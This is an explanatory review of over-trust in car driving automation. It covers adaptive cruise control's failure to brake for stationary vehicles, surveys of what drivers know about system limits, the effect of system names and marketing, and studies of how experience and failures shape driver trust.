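# Over-Trust in Driving Automation: Misunderstood System Limits and the Measurement of Appropriate Trust

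## What is over-trust in driving automation?

Over-trust in driving automation is trust that exceeds what the automation can do. Driving automation includes any system that steers, brakes or accelerates a car for a sustained time, from adaptive cruise control to driverless taxis. The idea of over-trust comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial plants. On the road, the worry is that a driver who expects the system to deal with a hazard will brake or steer late, or not at all, when the system does nothing.

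### What the systems do, and what the driver must do

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle in front. Many versions can follow that vehicle down to a standstill. In *About Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, Honda tells owners of the 2026 Prelude that they don't need to keep a foot on either pedal while this happens, but that they should always be ready to brake because the system has limited braking force.

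Lane-keeping assistance steers the car. Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests and rates new cars, distinguishes two kinds in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026). Lane centring helps keep the car in its lane, while lane keeping assist corrects the heading only when the car is about to drift over the edge line.

Partial automation combines ACC with lane centring, and some versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford sells both hands-on and hands-free versions, according to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Ford's Lane Centering Assist requires hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain roads, which the car identifies by GPS, while a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

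SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. ACC by itself is Level 1, and partial automation is Level 2. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the car without waiting for a prompt, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. At Level 3 the system drives by itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4 nobody has to stand by, because the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on, though its makers promise this only for certain areas and conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

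The driver's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3, but the driver cannot feel the change. A hands-free Level 2 car and a Level 3 car both steer themselves down the motorway, yet the driver of the Level 2 car is not allowed to look away to read a message. Level 2 drivers also need to step in fairly often. AAA, the American motoring club, tested partial automation in heavy traffic for its *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) and recorded a notable event, such as poor lane centring, every 2.3 miles on average with hands-on systems and every 7.2 miles with hands-off ones.

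### The stopped vehicle

Suppose a driver is following another car on a motorway with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on. The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a stopped vehicle ahead. Many ACC systems will not brake for it, and some will speed up because the slower car has gone. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes this case for the 2018 XC90. Below about 30 km/h (20 mph), the car brakes for the stationary vehicle. Above that speed, it ignores the vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed, so the driver has to brake.

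This is hard to guess because the same car will stop well in a queue, where the system was already following the vehicle ahead before it halted. The International Organization for Standardization's ACC standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), distinguishes the two cases. A full-speed-range system attempts to stop behind a vehicle that it is already tracking, but is "not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects".

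The reason has to do with radar, which measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap to it is closing. If a car is moving at speed *v*, the gap to anything fixed to the ground closes at *v* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the object's angle from the direction of travel. For objects almost straight ahead, that is about *v*. A stopped car therefore gives about the same speed reading as the sign gantry above it, the guardrail on the bend beyond it and a metal plate in the road. Many car radars are also poor at measuring how high or how wide a distant object is. A moving vehicle stands out because its speed reading is different.

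Because readings from stationary objects follow a known pattern, software can identify and discard them together. Texas Instruments (2024) describes this step, called clutter removal, for a rear-facing blind-spot radar, and the geometry is the same for a forward-facing one. If the software discards fewer readings, the car can brake needlessly, which is also dangerous on a fast road with traffic close behind. The maker of one older ACC system told owners in its manual (reproduced by ManualsOnline) that the car could respond to signs and guardrails on curves and that this was normal.

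Ford made this trade-off explicitly. According to NHTSA, Ford designed its ACC not to respond to reported stationary objects when the car approaches at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because such reports may be false at long distances. Euro NCAP credits ACC only with braking of up to about 5 m/s². At that rate a car needs about 77 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, so the system must classify a distant reflection before the car gets that close. If the car ahead hides the obstacle until late, the remaining distance may be too short. Ford combines radar with a camera, which can help by recognising the shape of a vehicle, but NHTSA adds that performance may suffer in poor light.

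### Does the limit still hold?

Carmakers have warned of this limit for almost twenty years. A 2007 Cadillac manual, available as ManualsOnline's *Stationary or Very Slow-Moving Objects*, warns that the car may accelerate towards a stopped vehicle that appears when the lead vehicle changes lanes. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems*, for the 2022 Wagoneer, states that ACC does not react to stationary objects, including a disabled vehicle. The limit also applies to partial automation. Volvo's *Change of target with cruise control functions* gives the same 30 km/h threshold for Pilot Assist, its partial automation system, in the S90, and Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* repeats it for a 2023 model. Euro NCAP's *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) attributed the problem to algorithms that had difficulty identifying stationary objects, and counted the lane-change scenario,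 which it calls the "cut-out", among the hardest.

Cars on sale in 2025 and 2026 now differ in how well their adaptive cruise control (ACC) responds to stationary vehicles. Euro NCAP scores ACC against a stationary car at speeds from 60 to 130 km/h. It also scores the cut-out, in which the cruise control is set to 70 or 90 km/h and a lead vehicle starts to swerve three seconds before it would hit the obstacle. A car gets full marks only if its ACC avoids the collision without help from emergency braking. Some systems can probably pass, since the test would have little point otherwise. But the incentive is slight, because the car-to-car cut-out is worth one point out of 40 in that part of the assessment. Weak systems were also on sale as recently as October 2024, when Euro NCAP declined to recommend the BYD Atto 3, partly because its ACC did poorly against stationary vehicles, as ETSC reported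 in *"Wide differences" in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP*.

The newest manuals still warn about stopped vehicles. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* lists them among the things that a 2027 model's sensor cannot detect, and adds that the system may not immediately detect a vehicle revealed by a lane change. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* says that a Model Y may not brake in that situation, especially above 50 mph (80 km/h). ISO has kept its exemption for stationary objects in the draft of the next ACC standard. In 2026 the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, noted a general lack of federal standards for Level 2 systems. It also found that even the latest BlueCruise software would not have prevented two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's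 Glaring Limitations*.

Manuals are imperfect evidence, though, because a maker has legal reasons to promise little. A warning that a car "may not" brake is compatible with a car that usually does. The warning in Tesla's manual may be an example. In 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese motoring outlet, closed a highway and put 36 cars through up to six hazards each. One was the cut-out, with traffic alongside that left little room to swerve. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives no count for that hazard, but reports that most cars failed or did only moderately well in each of the six. The Xiaomi SU7 braked for the stopped car, released the brakes, braked again and hit it. Both Teslas passed. The average pass rate across all fifteen motorway and city scenarios was 35.74%, according to iChongqing. Electrek also noticed that cars of the same brand got different results in the same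 scenario, so repeating the test might well change the ranking.

"ACC does not brake for stopped vehicles" was a decent rule of thumb for older cars, but it is false for some new ones. A driver still cannot tell from the feature's name, or from having watched it work in a queue, whether a particular car will brake for a stopped vehicle at a particular speed.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

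Whether a driver expects adaptive cruise control (ACC) to brake is part of the driver's mental model, which is what the driver believes the system does, how it works and where it fails. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a mental model as the driver's cognitive representation of what the vehicle can do. Someone who thinks ACC brakes for any vehicle in the lane has a mental model that leaves out one of the system's limits.

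*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that supplied the field's vocabulary, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system on, looking away or not braking. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They distinguish trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, including workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

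Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual capability, or trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds this capability is over-trust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the corresponding errors of behaviour. Over-trust may lead to misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately after inadvertently violating an assumption on which its proper use depends. Distrust may lead to disuse, which is rejecting what the automation is able to do.

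All of this is relative to a situation. Take a Ford with the 62 mph cut-off and a driver who trusts it to brake for stopped vehicles. At 55 mph in daylight that trust may be about right. At 65 mph it is over-trust, although nothing about the driver has changed. (Lee and See have further terms, resolution and specificity, for how closely trust follows such changes.)

A false belief, too much trust and dangerous behaviour are separate faults that do not always occur together, as the example of the stopped vehicle shows.

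A driver can trust automation without relying on it. She may be quite sure that the car would brake, but still keep her eyes on the road and her foot near the pedal out of habit, or leave the system off because the trip is short. Lee and See note that an operator may also lack the time to switch the automation on, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

A driver can also rely on automation without trusting it. Someone who has read the manual and doubts the system may still leave it on while turning round to a crying child. For those few seconds, only the system can brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. This is not over-trust, but a resulting crash would look the same from outside as one caused by over-trust.

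A false belief about the system may also never matter. One driver may wrongly think that the car brakes for stopped vehicles at any speed, but use ACC only in slow queues. Another may hold the same belief, but always brake on first seeing an obstacle. Both would get a question about the system's limits wrong, but the mistake puts neither in much danger.

### The claim about knowledge and safety

Much safety advice assumes that an incomplete mental model raises trust above what is warranted, which makes reliance unsafe. The usual remedy is therefore to improve drivers' understanding of the system. Euro NCAP, in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), holds that assisted driving can be safe only if consumers understand their role, know how to operate the system and are aware of its limitations. Walker and colleagues describe the mechanism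 as a loop. The driver's mental model sets expectations, which form the basis for trust. Trust affects how far the driver relies on the system, and the driver then revises the model in response to what the car does.

The claim is plausible, but each of its steps needs to be tested. A driver who does not know a system's limits may know as little about its strengths, so learning more could raise trust. Extra trust may have little effect on behavior if habit, tiredness or a ringing phone has more influence on where the driver looks. Relying on a car that will not brake for a stopped vehicle causes harm only when one appears and the driver responds too late, so a study that measures only beliefs or attitudes has not shown a danger on the road.

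## What do drivers get wrong about system limits, and why?

Drivers mostly know what ACC and lane centring are for, but they know much less about when the systems stop working. How well they think they understand the systems is a poor guide to how much they know.

### Tested and self-rated knowledge

In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 US drivers in August and September 2025 for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the motoring club. The drivers marked 28 statements true or false, 16 about ACC and 12 about lane centring. Examples include "ACC provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent" (false) and "sun glare may affect lane centring" (true).

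The 2,267 drivers who had bought their main car in the past five years got about 65% of the ACC statements right and 67% of those about lane centring. Guessing alone would get about 50%. If a driver knows the answers to a share *k* of the statements and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 65% corresponds to knowing about 30% of the answers. But a driver could also score 65% by knowing 65% of the answers and holding firm false beliefs about the rest. The total score doesn't distinguish large gaps in knowledge from confident errors. It also doesn't show whether drivers overestimate or underestimate the system, which is what matters for over-trust.

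Self-ratings were higher. Among buyers with ACC, 44% of those who had bought new and 38% of those who had bought used chose the top category, for people who felt they understood how the system works and could confidently use a similar one in another vehicle. Only 2% said they didn't understand it. New-car buyers rated themselves higher than used-car buyers did, but the two groups did equally well on the test. About 31% of each group were unsure whether their own ACC worked in stop-and-go traffic.

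Mason and colleagues also divided each driver's confidence by their share of correct answers. For ACC, the ratio averaged 1.09 among new-car buyers and 1.04 among used-car buyers. Although these ratios are close to 1, they probably don't show good calibration, because someone who guessed every answer should report no confidence but would still get half of them right. Average confidence was about 65%, close to what the survey labelled "moderate", which is rather high for people who may know a third of the answers.

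The exact figures may be inaccurate because the respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform, with too few older people and people without a college education, and nobody checked what their cars could do. A general test is also a poor measure of whether drivers understand limits that vary between cars, such as braking for stopped vehicles, so a driver who understands her own car could lose marks.

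Earlier surveys found similar ignorance about older systems. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, summarises several. In 2008, Jenness and colleagues found that 72% of ACC owners were unaware of some critical limitations. In 2016, McDonald and colleagues found that only 17% of US respondents correctly answered questions about ACC, and their 2018 survey for the AAA Foundation again found that drivers often did not know what their systems could and could not do. DeGuzman and Donmez reported in 2021 that owners knew barely more than non-owners. These percentages do not show a trend, because each survey asked different people different questions about different cars.

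The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023) tested 2,529 US adults on ACC and lane-keeping assistance and compared the top and bottom quarters of scorers. Both groups rated their own knowledge about equally and tended to understand the basic functions of ACC, but they differed in their knowledge of its limitations. People with weak knowledge and high confidence reported using the systems most often, so the people most exposed to system limits may include many who do not expect them.

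### Hands on or hands off

Owners also misunderstand whether they must hold the wheel, a more basic matter than radar range. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 US owners between August 2023 and March 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. All used their partial automation at least sometimes and had passed a screening test on the symbols in its display. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, while GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving on certain roads.

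| System | Hands-free by design? | Owners who thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer | Owners who said they never took both hands off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% | 19% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% | 33% |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes, on certain roads | 34% | 25% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on certain roads | 47% | 22% |

Overall, owners of hands-on and hands-free systems were about equally likely (roughly 41% in each group) to think that they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Many Tesla and Nissan owners overestimated their hands-on systems, while 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners underestimated their hands-free systems, thinking that these were not meant for extended hands-free use.

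The survey's wording may explain part of this. It asked how long the system "lets" people drive hands-free, and a Tesla owner who has gone 30 seconds without an alert has some reason to say that the car lets him. Mueller and colleagues suggest that confusion about monitoring and reminders could explain the answers. But the same pattern appeared in a question about steering. After watching a video of a car moving from one side of its lane to the other, most owners of every make said their lane centring would stay on while they steered like this. That was true of the Ford and Nissan systems, but the manoeuvre switched lane centring off in the Tesla and GM systems, so a driver who expected it to keep steering afterwards could be mistaken about who was steering.

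### Systems that do more

Newer systems give drivers more to learn. The Hong Kong study surveyed 287 Chinese owners of cars that can also change lanes by themselves, with systems such as Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot and XPeng's Navigation Guided Pilot. Owners rated their agreement with 49 statements from 1 to 6, and each answer scored lower the further it was from the perfect one. Perfect answers to every statement would score 100, and random answers would average 50.

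Only 27 owners (9%) had a good knowledge of both ACC and lane centring. Another 56 understood ACC and the systems' limitations but were weak on lane centring, 124 had middling knowledge, and 80 were weak in all areas. Nobody scored 70 or higher on the other functions, such as automatic lane changes and responses to traffic lights. The sample came from car forums and owners' chat groups, whose members are probably keener than most, so the results may well overstate how much Chinese owners in general know.

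*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* offers software updates as one explanation. Manufacturers send new functions to cars over the air, and functions also differ between brands, so owners have to keep learning. This is plausible, and it means that even a driver who learned a limit correctly when buying the car could later be wrong because an update changed it. However, the study did not compare owners before and after an update, so it shows that drivers know little about the newer functions, but not how much of that is due to updates and how much to the functions being new.

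### Sellers and manuals

Many buyers first hear about a system from the person selling them the car. Among people who had bought a car with ACC, 66% of new-car buyers and 52% of used-car buyers told Mason and colleagues that the seller had mentioned it. But only 12% of the new-car buyers and 6% of the used-car buyers recalled hearing when ACC might not work as expected. For lane centring, the figures were 10% and 7%. Slightly more recalled hearing about the conditions the systems need to operate, but no more than 15% of any group. By contrast, 47% of new-car buyers heard a positive opinion of ACC from the seller, and 1% heard a negative one.

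These figures rely on people's memories, some of conversations five years earlier. People may forget a warning about faded lane lines sooner than praise for a feature, so the true figures could be higher. Still, sellers do not always know the limits themselves. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes an earlier study by Abraham and colleagues, based on blind interviews with salespeople for six brands around Boston. Many of the salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems.

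People who drive somebody else's car are told even less about its systems. Among people who rented a car with ACC, 19% said someone had mentioned the system when they first used the car. The figure was 40% for borrowers, presumably because the owner was a friend or relative and was often sitting next to them.

Most or all of the missing information is in the manual. But only about half of the buyers whose cars came with a manual had read about adaptive cruise control (ACC) in it, compared with 28% of borrowers and 20% of renters. Most buyers who tried to learn about ACC did so by driving with it. More reading also might not fix the problem. In the 2023 survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that the group with weak knowledge had learned from the manual, while the group with strong knowledge had learned by trial and error. This is only a correlation, and people who find a system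 confusing may be the ones who open the manual.

In the 2026 survey, 88% of drivers expressed interest in learning about a new car's systems when buying one. Mason and colleagues ran a small test of this interest by ending the survey with a link to a guide that took about five minutes to read. Of the people who reached the link, 11% opened it and 4% looked at any of the information. Telling people how many questions they had got right reduced the share who opened the guide to 6%, compared with 14% of those who saw a plain link. Perhaps people who take surveys for money just want to finish. Even so, if a carmaker relies on owners to look things up later, this evidence suggests that most of them won't.

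### Names and advertising

People who never open a manual still see names and advertisements. Singer and Jenness cite two surveys on the name "Autopilot". Nees (2018) found that consumers associated it with a higher level of automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020) found that people were more likely to consider various non-driving tasks safe with a system called Autopilot than with competing systems.

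Owners don't necessarily take their beliefs straight from a system's name. In the IIHS survey, 45% of Tesla owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, but so did 38% of the Nissan owners, whose system has "Assist" in its name. Advertising can also fail to get a true message across. Mueller and colleagues were surprised that so many GM and Ford owners thought their systems unsuited to hands-free driving, given that both companies advertise this capability heavily.

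These surveys don't compare people who learned about the same car in different ways. Singer and Jenness made that comparison on a real road. Between August and October 2019, they put 90 drivers who had never driven a car with partial automation in a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. They covered the car's logos and used made-up names for the system. Half of the drivers learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed what the system could do and how much work it would save. Within each half, some drivers read a printed guide, some watched a video and some rode along for a demonstration.

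Both versions contained the essential safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis and manner. The DriveAssist guide showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver unscrewed a water bottle with both hands and drank, and the narrator, lively elsewhere, read the limitations quickly and flatly. The researcher who demonstrated AutonoDrive raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

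After this training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. If safety depended only on knowing the driver's duty, the two versions would have done equally well. But the drivers had different ideas about what the car would do:

- Singer and Jenness described eight situations that could lead to a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane or a car alongside moving over. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid the collision without the driver's help. In most of them it probably would not have.
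- They also described 18 situations that called for control of speed and steering, including a toll booth with a 10 mph limit. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven, and leaned the same way in the other eleven.
- Depending on the type of training, between 80% and 100% of DriveAssist drivers knew that the system did not respond to vehicles beside or behind the car. For AutonoDrive drivers the range was 27% to 80%.
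- AutonoDrive drivers were more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual while using the system.

With so many questions, one or two differences might be due to chance, especially as the tests only looked for higher confidence in the AutonoDrive group. Differences on eight out of eight are harder to attribute to chance, even though people who expect the system to handle a deer are likely to expect it to handle a motorcycle too.

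The drivers then drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. In the stretches the researchers analysed, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for DriveAssist drivers. The difference shows greater confidence among AutonoDrive drivers, but not misuse, because Super Cruise permits hands-free driving.

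A better test of danger came near the end of the mapped road, when the system handed back control without advance notice. The steering wheel flashed red and the car beeped. Most drivers took hold of the wheel within four seconds, but 15 took longer. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. The materials had no statistically significant effect on whether drivers responded within four seconds (*p* = 0.22). The type of training did have a significant effect, and drivers who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to respond in time.

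The takeover result is hard to interpret. The researcher told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest takeover times, and some drivers may have waited because they expected the expert beside them to speak up. Others had already experienced a handover earlier in the drive, possibly because of low sun. The study gives good evidence that presentation changed beliefs, fair evidence that it changed where people kept their hands and feet, and only weak evidence that it delayed their response.

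After the drive, the two groups' answers about collisions were closer together, differing significantly in three of the eight situations. Unfortunately, this was because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident in five of them, while the AutonoDrive drivers had not changed their minds. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%. Nothing on the route had tested most of these beliefs.

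It is unclear how much of this was due to the name, because the wording, pictures and tone changed with it. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more, so recognizing that a name is misleading is apparently not enough to undo the impression that comes with it.

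### Rules on what companies may say

California has taken the strongest action against particular system names. In December 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though cars with these features could not drive themselves then and still could not. An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

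Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. But Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. According to EVMagz, it argued that the department had failed to prove that consumers were misled into thinking the cars needed no human supervision.

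Tesla has a point about the evidence. The department's announcement compares the advertisements with what the cars can do, but cites no findings about what buyers believed. The surveys by Nees and Teoh examine what the name suggests to consumers, but they do not show how many Tesla owners were misled, or by which words.

A similar gap affected a separate case brought by Tesla customers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. That statement was about the cars' hardware, so the ruling does not settle whether the names mislead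 drivers about when to intervene.

Elsewhere, the rules cover descriptions of these systems more generally. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, sets requirements for driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for systems of roughly Level 2. It forbids manufacturers from describing a system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation. In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to make the limits of combined driver assistance clear and not to exaggerate what it can do. Both measures address what companies publish rather than what drivers come to believe.

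The AutonoDrive materials would be hard to regulate under any of these rules. They contained no false statement and left out no important warning, so a ban on false claims would not cover them. A ban on certain words would remove the name but leave the image of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. A rule against misleading descriptions could cover them in principle, but to apply it, a regulator would probably need to show people the materials and ask what they expect the car to do, as Singer and Jenness did.

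## Does experience correct a wrong mental model?

Most buyers who try to learn about ACC do so by driving with it, so it matters whether driving corrects their misunderstandings. It seems to correct those that show up on many trips. It is much less effective for limits that drivers rarely encounter, such as ACC not braking for a stopped vehicle on a fast road, and drivers can grow more confident without learning anything about these limits.

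### The feedback loop

The loop that Walker and colleagues describe in their 2023 review starts before the first drive. Someone who has just bought her first car with ACC already has a rough idea of what it does, shaped by the media, the people she knows and her own personality, so she trusts it to some degree.

A driver's trust affects when she relies on the system, for example whether she leaves it on in heavy rain or how long she waits before braking. Her reliance affects which situations she sees the system handle. After each one, she judges whether she was right to rely on the system and adjusts her mental model, so she begins the next trip with slightly more or less trust.

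A driver's trust partly determines what evidence she gets. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) includes this effect in a mathematical model of how operators choose between automatic and manual control, in which the results of earlier decisions can change later events. A driver who distrusts ACC in rain and switches it off never finds out how well it works there. Braking as soon as she sees a stopped vehicle is safe, but it doesn't show her whether the car would have braked, so her belief doesn't change. Waiting would show her what the car does, but she might crash.

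Learning from experience also depends on the driver watching the car. Walker and colleagues point out that other activities may hinder calibration, because someone watching a film does not see how the car behaves.

Drivers may also draw the wrong lesson from what they see. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 interview study, describes a near miss in which another vehicle ran a red light and the participant's car "swerved right out of the way". The participant concluded that the system had saved them. It may have, but one successful swerve at a junction is little evidence of how the system would respond to stopped vehicles on a motorway. Many participants said they had become familiar with their systems gradually, through repeated use. Consistent behaviour is a good reason to trust a system only in the situations where it has behaved consistently.

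### Why a rare limit escapes the loop

Suppose a driver has a one-in-500 chance of meeting a particular system limit on each trip, and that trips are independent. The chance of not having met it after *n* trips is (1 − 1/500)^*n*. After 100 trips, or ten weeks of commuting, about 82% of drivers would not have met the limit. It would take about 346 trips for half of them to meet it. After 1,000 trips, or roughly two years of commuting, about 14% still would not have met it.

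The one-in-500 figure is an illustration. If the risk varies between drivers but still averages one in 500, more than 82% of them will not have encountered the limit after 100 trips, because more of the encounters happen to drivers who have already had one.

A hundred uneventful trips should hardly change a driver's belief about whether her car brakes for stopped vehicles. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that it does, and later remembers only that nothing went wrong. A trouble-free record was certain if the car does brake for them, and had an 82% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to 1/(1 + 0.82), or about 55%. If she also remembers that no stopped vehicle ever appeared, it should stay at 50%.

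According to a 2025 review by Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors*, Llaneras found in 2007 that 99% of ACC users did not know that the system failed to recognise stationary vehicles, even though they had used it. Nearly all ACC systems had this limit at the time. The review also cites DeGuzman and Donmez's finding that owners tended to overestimate what their systems could do.

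### Ten drives on one route

Experience can even weaken correct knowledge. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 drivers who had never used ACC. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove a test car along the same route ten times in two months.

Trust rose steeply at first and settled at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, by which time each driver had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. It did not decline after that. The rise followed a power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice, such as from one drive to two or from five to ten, brings the same proportional change.

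Limits that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation that covers the same study, reports a similar loss in a simulator experiment that Beggiato and Krems published in 2013.

These drivers began with better information than most buyers, and they lost some of it. Since their trust stayed high, they probably drifted towards over-trust in the situations that the route did not include. But the sample was small, and no comparison group read the manual without driving afterwards, so ordinary forgetting over two months may explain part of the loss. Whatever the cause, ten drives did not prevent it. Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of the system's limits.

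### Six months of ownership

Owners drive further and on more varied roads than 15 volunteers on a test route. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed new owners for six months in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and 37 finished. The owners took the same test six times, answering 20 true-or-false questions and rating their confidence in each answer from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The test also included three traffic scenarios.

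| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on what ACC does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Score on its limits | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 4) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The owners knew from the start what ACC does. Their scores on its limits rose by about eight points, mostly in the first month, but the overall rise narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Their confidence rose much more clearly (*p* < 0.001). Between week 4 and week 24, they became more confident while their knowledge of the limits barely improved. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the same questions again.

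Owners also varied widely around these averages. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The two groups that ended with strong knowledge, 18 owners in all, had gained an average of 15 and 25 points. The other two groups, with 19 owners, ended with weak knowledge, and their average scores had fallen. Twelve of these 19 owners were nearly as confident as the best-informed owners, although they averaged only 67%. Over the six months, their average score had dropped by about four points while their confidence had risen by 0.7.

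This division probably exaggerates how differently the owners learned. Someone who guessed well on the last test would be placed in a strong group and also appear to have improved, and the reverse is true for someone who guessed badly. Still, about a third of the owners finished the six months confident but not very well informed.

Carney and colleagues also compared the owners with drivers from an earlier experiment. The owners knew more than a group that had received almost no training, but less than one that had received a short, thorough introduction to ACC. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the researchers had also screened people for that experiment. At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which ACC failed to detect a slow motorcycle, and they responded later than the trained group had. Nobody had tested the owners' driving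 at the start, so it is unclear whether six months with ACC had made them respond any faster.

Both studies of real driving cover only ACC. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of research on partial automation that follows drivers systematically over time and in cities, where these systems are becoming more common.

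### After a failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested whether experiencing a failure has a lasting effect on a driver's trust. The 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and nobody told them about the system's limits. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive.

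Drivers trusted and relied on the automation less when the danger was visible. The first drive was sunny and smooth. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second. The average number of times drivers took control rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

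In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% of its previous level after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

Ebinger and colleagues found that among the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully during the drive. Their attention changed faster than their trust. They watched the road more when the car first failed but soon returned to the video, and by the end they were watching the road about as much as at the start.

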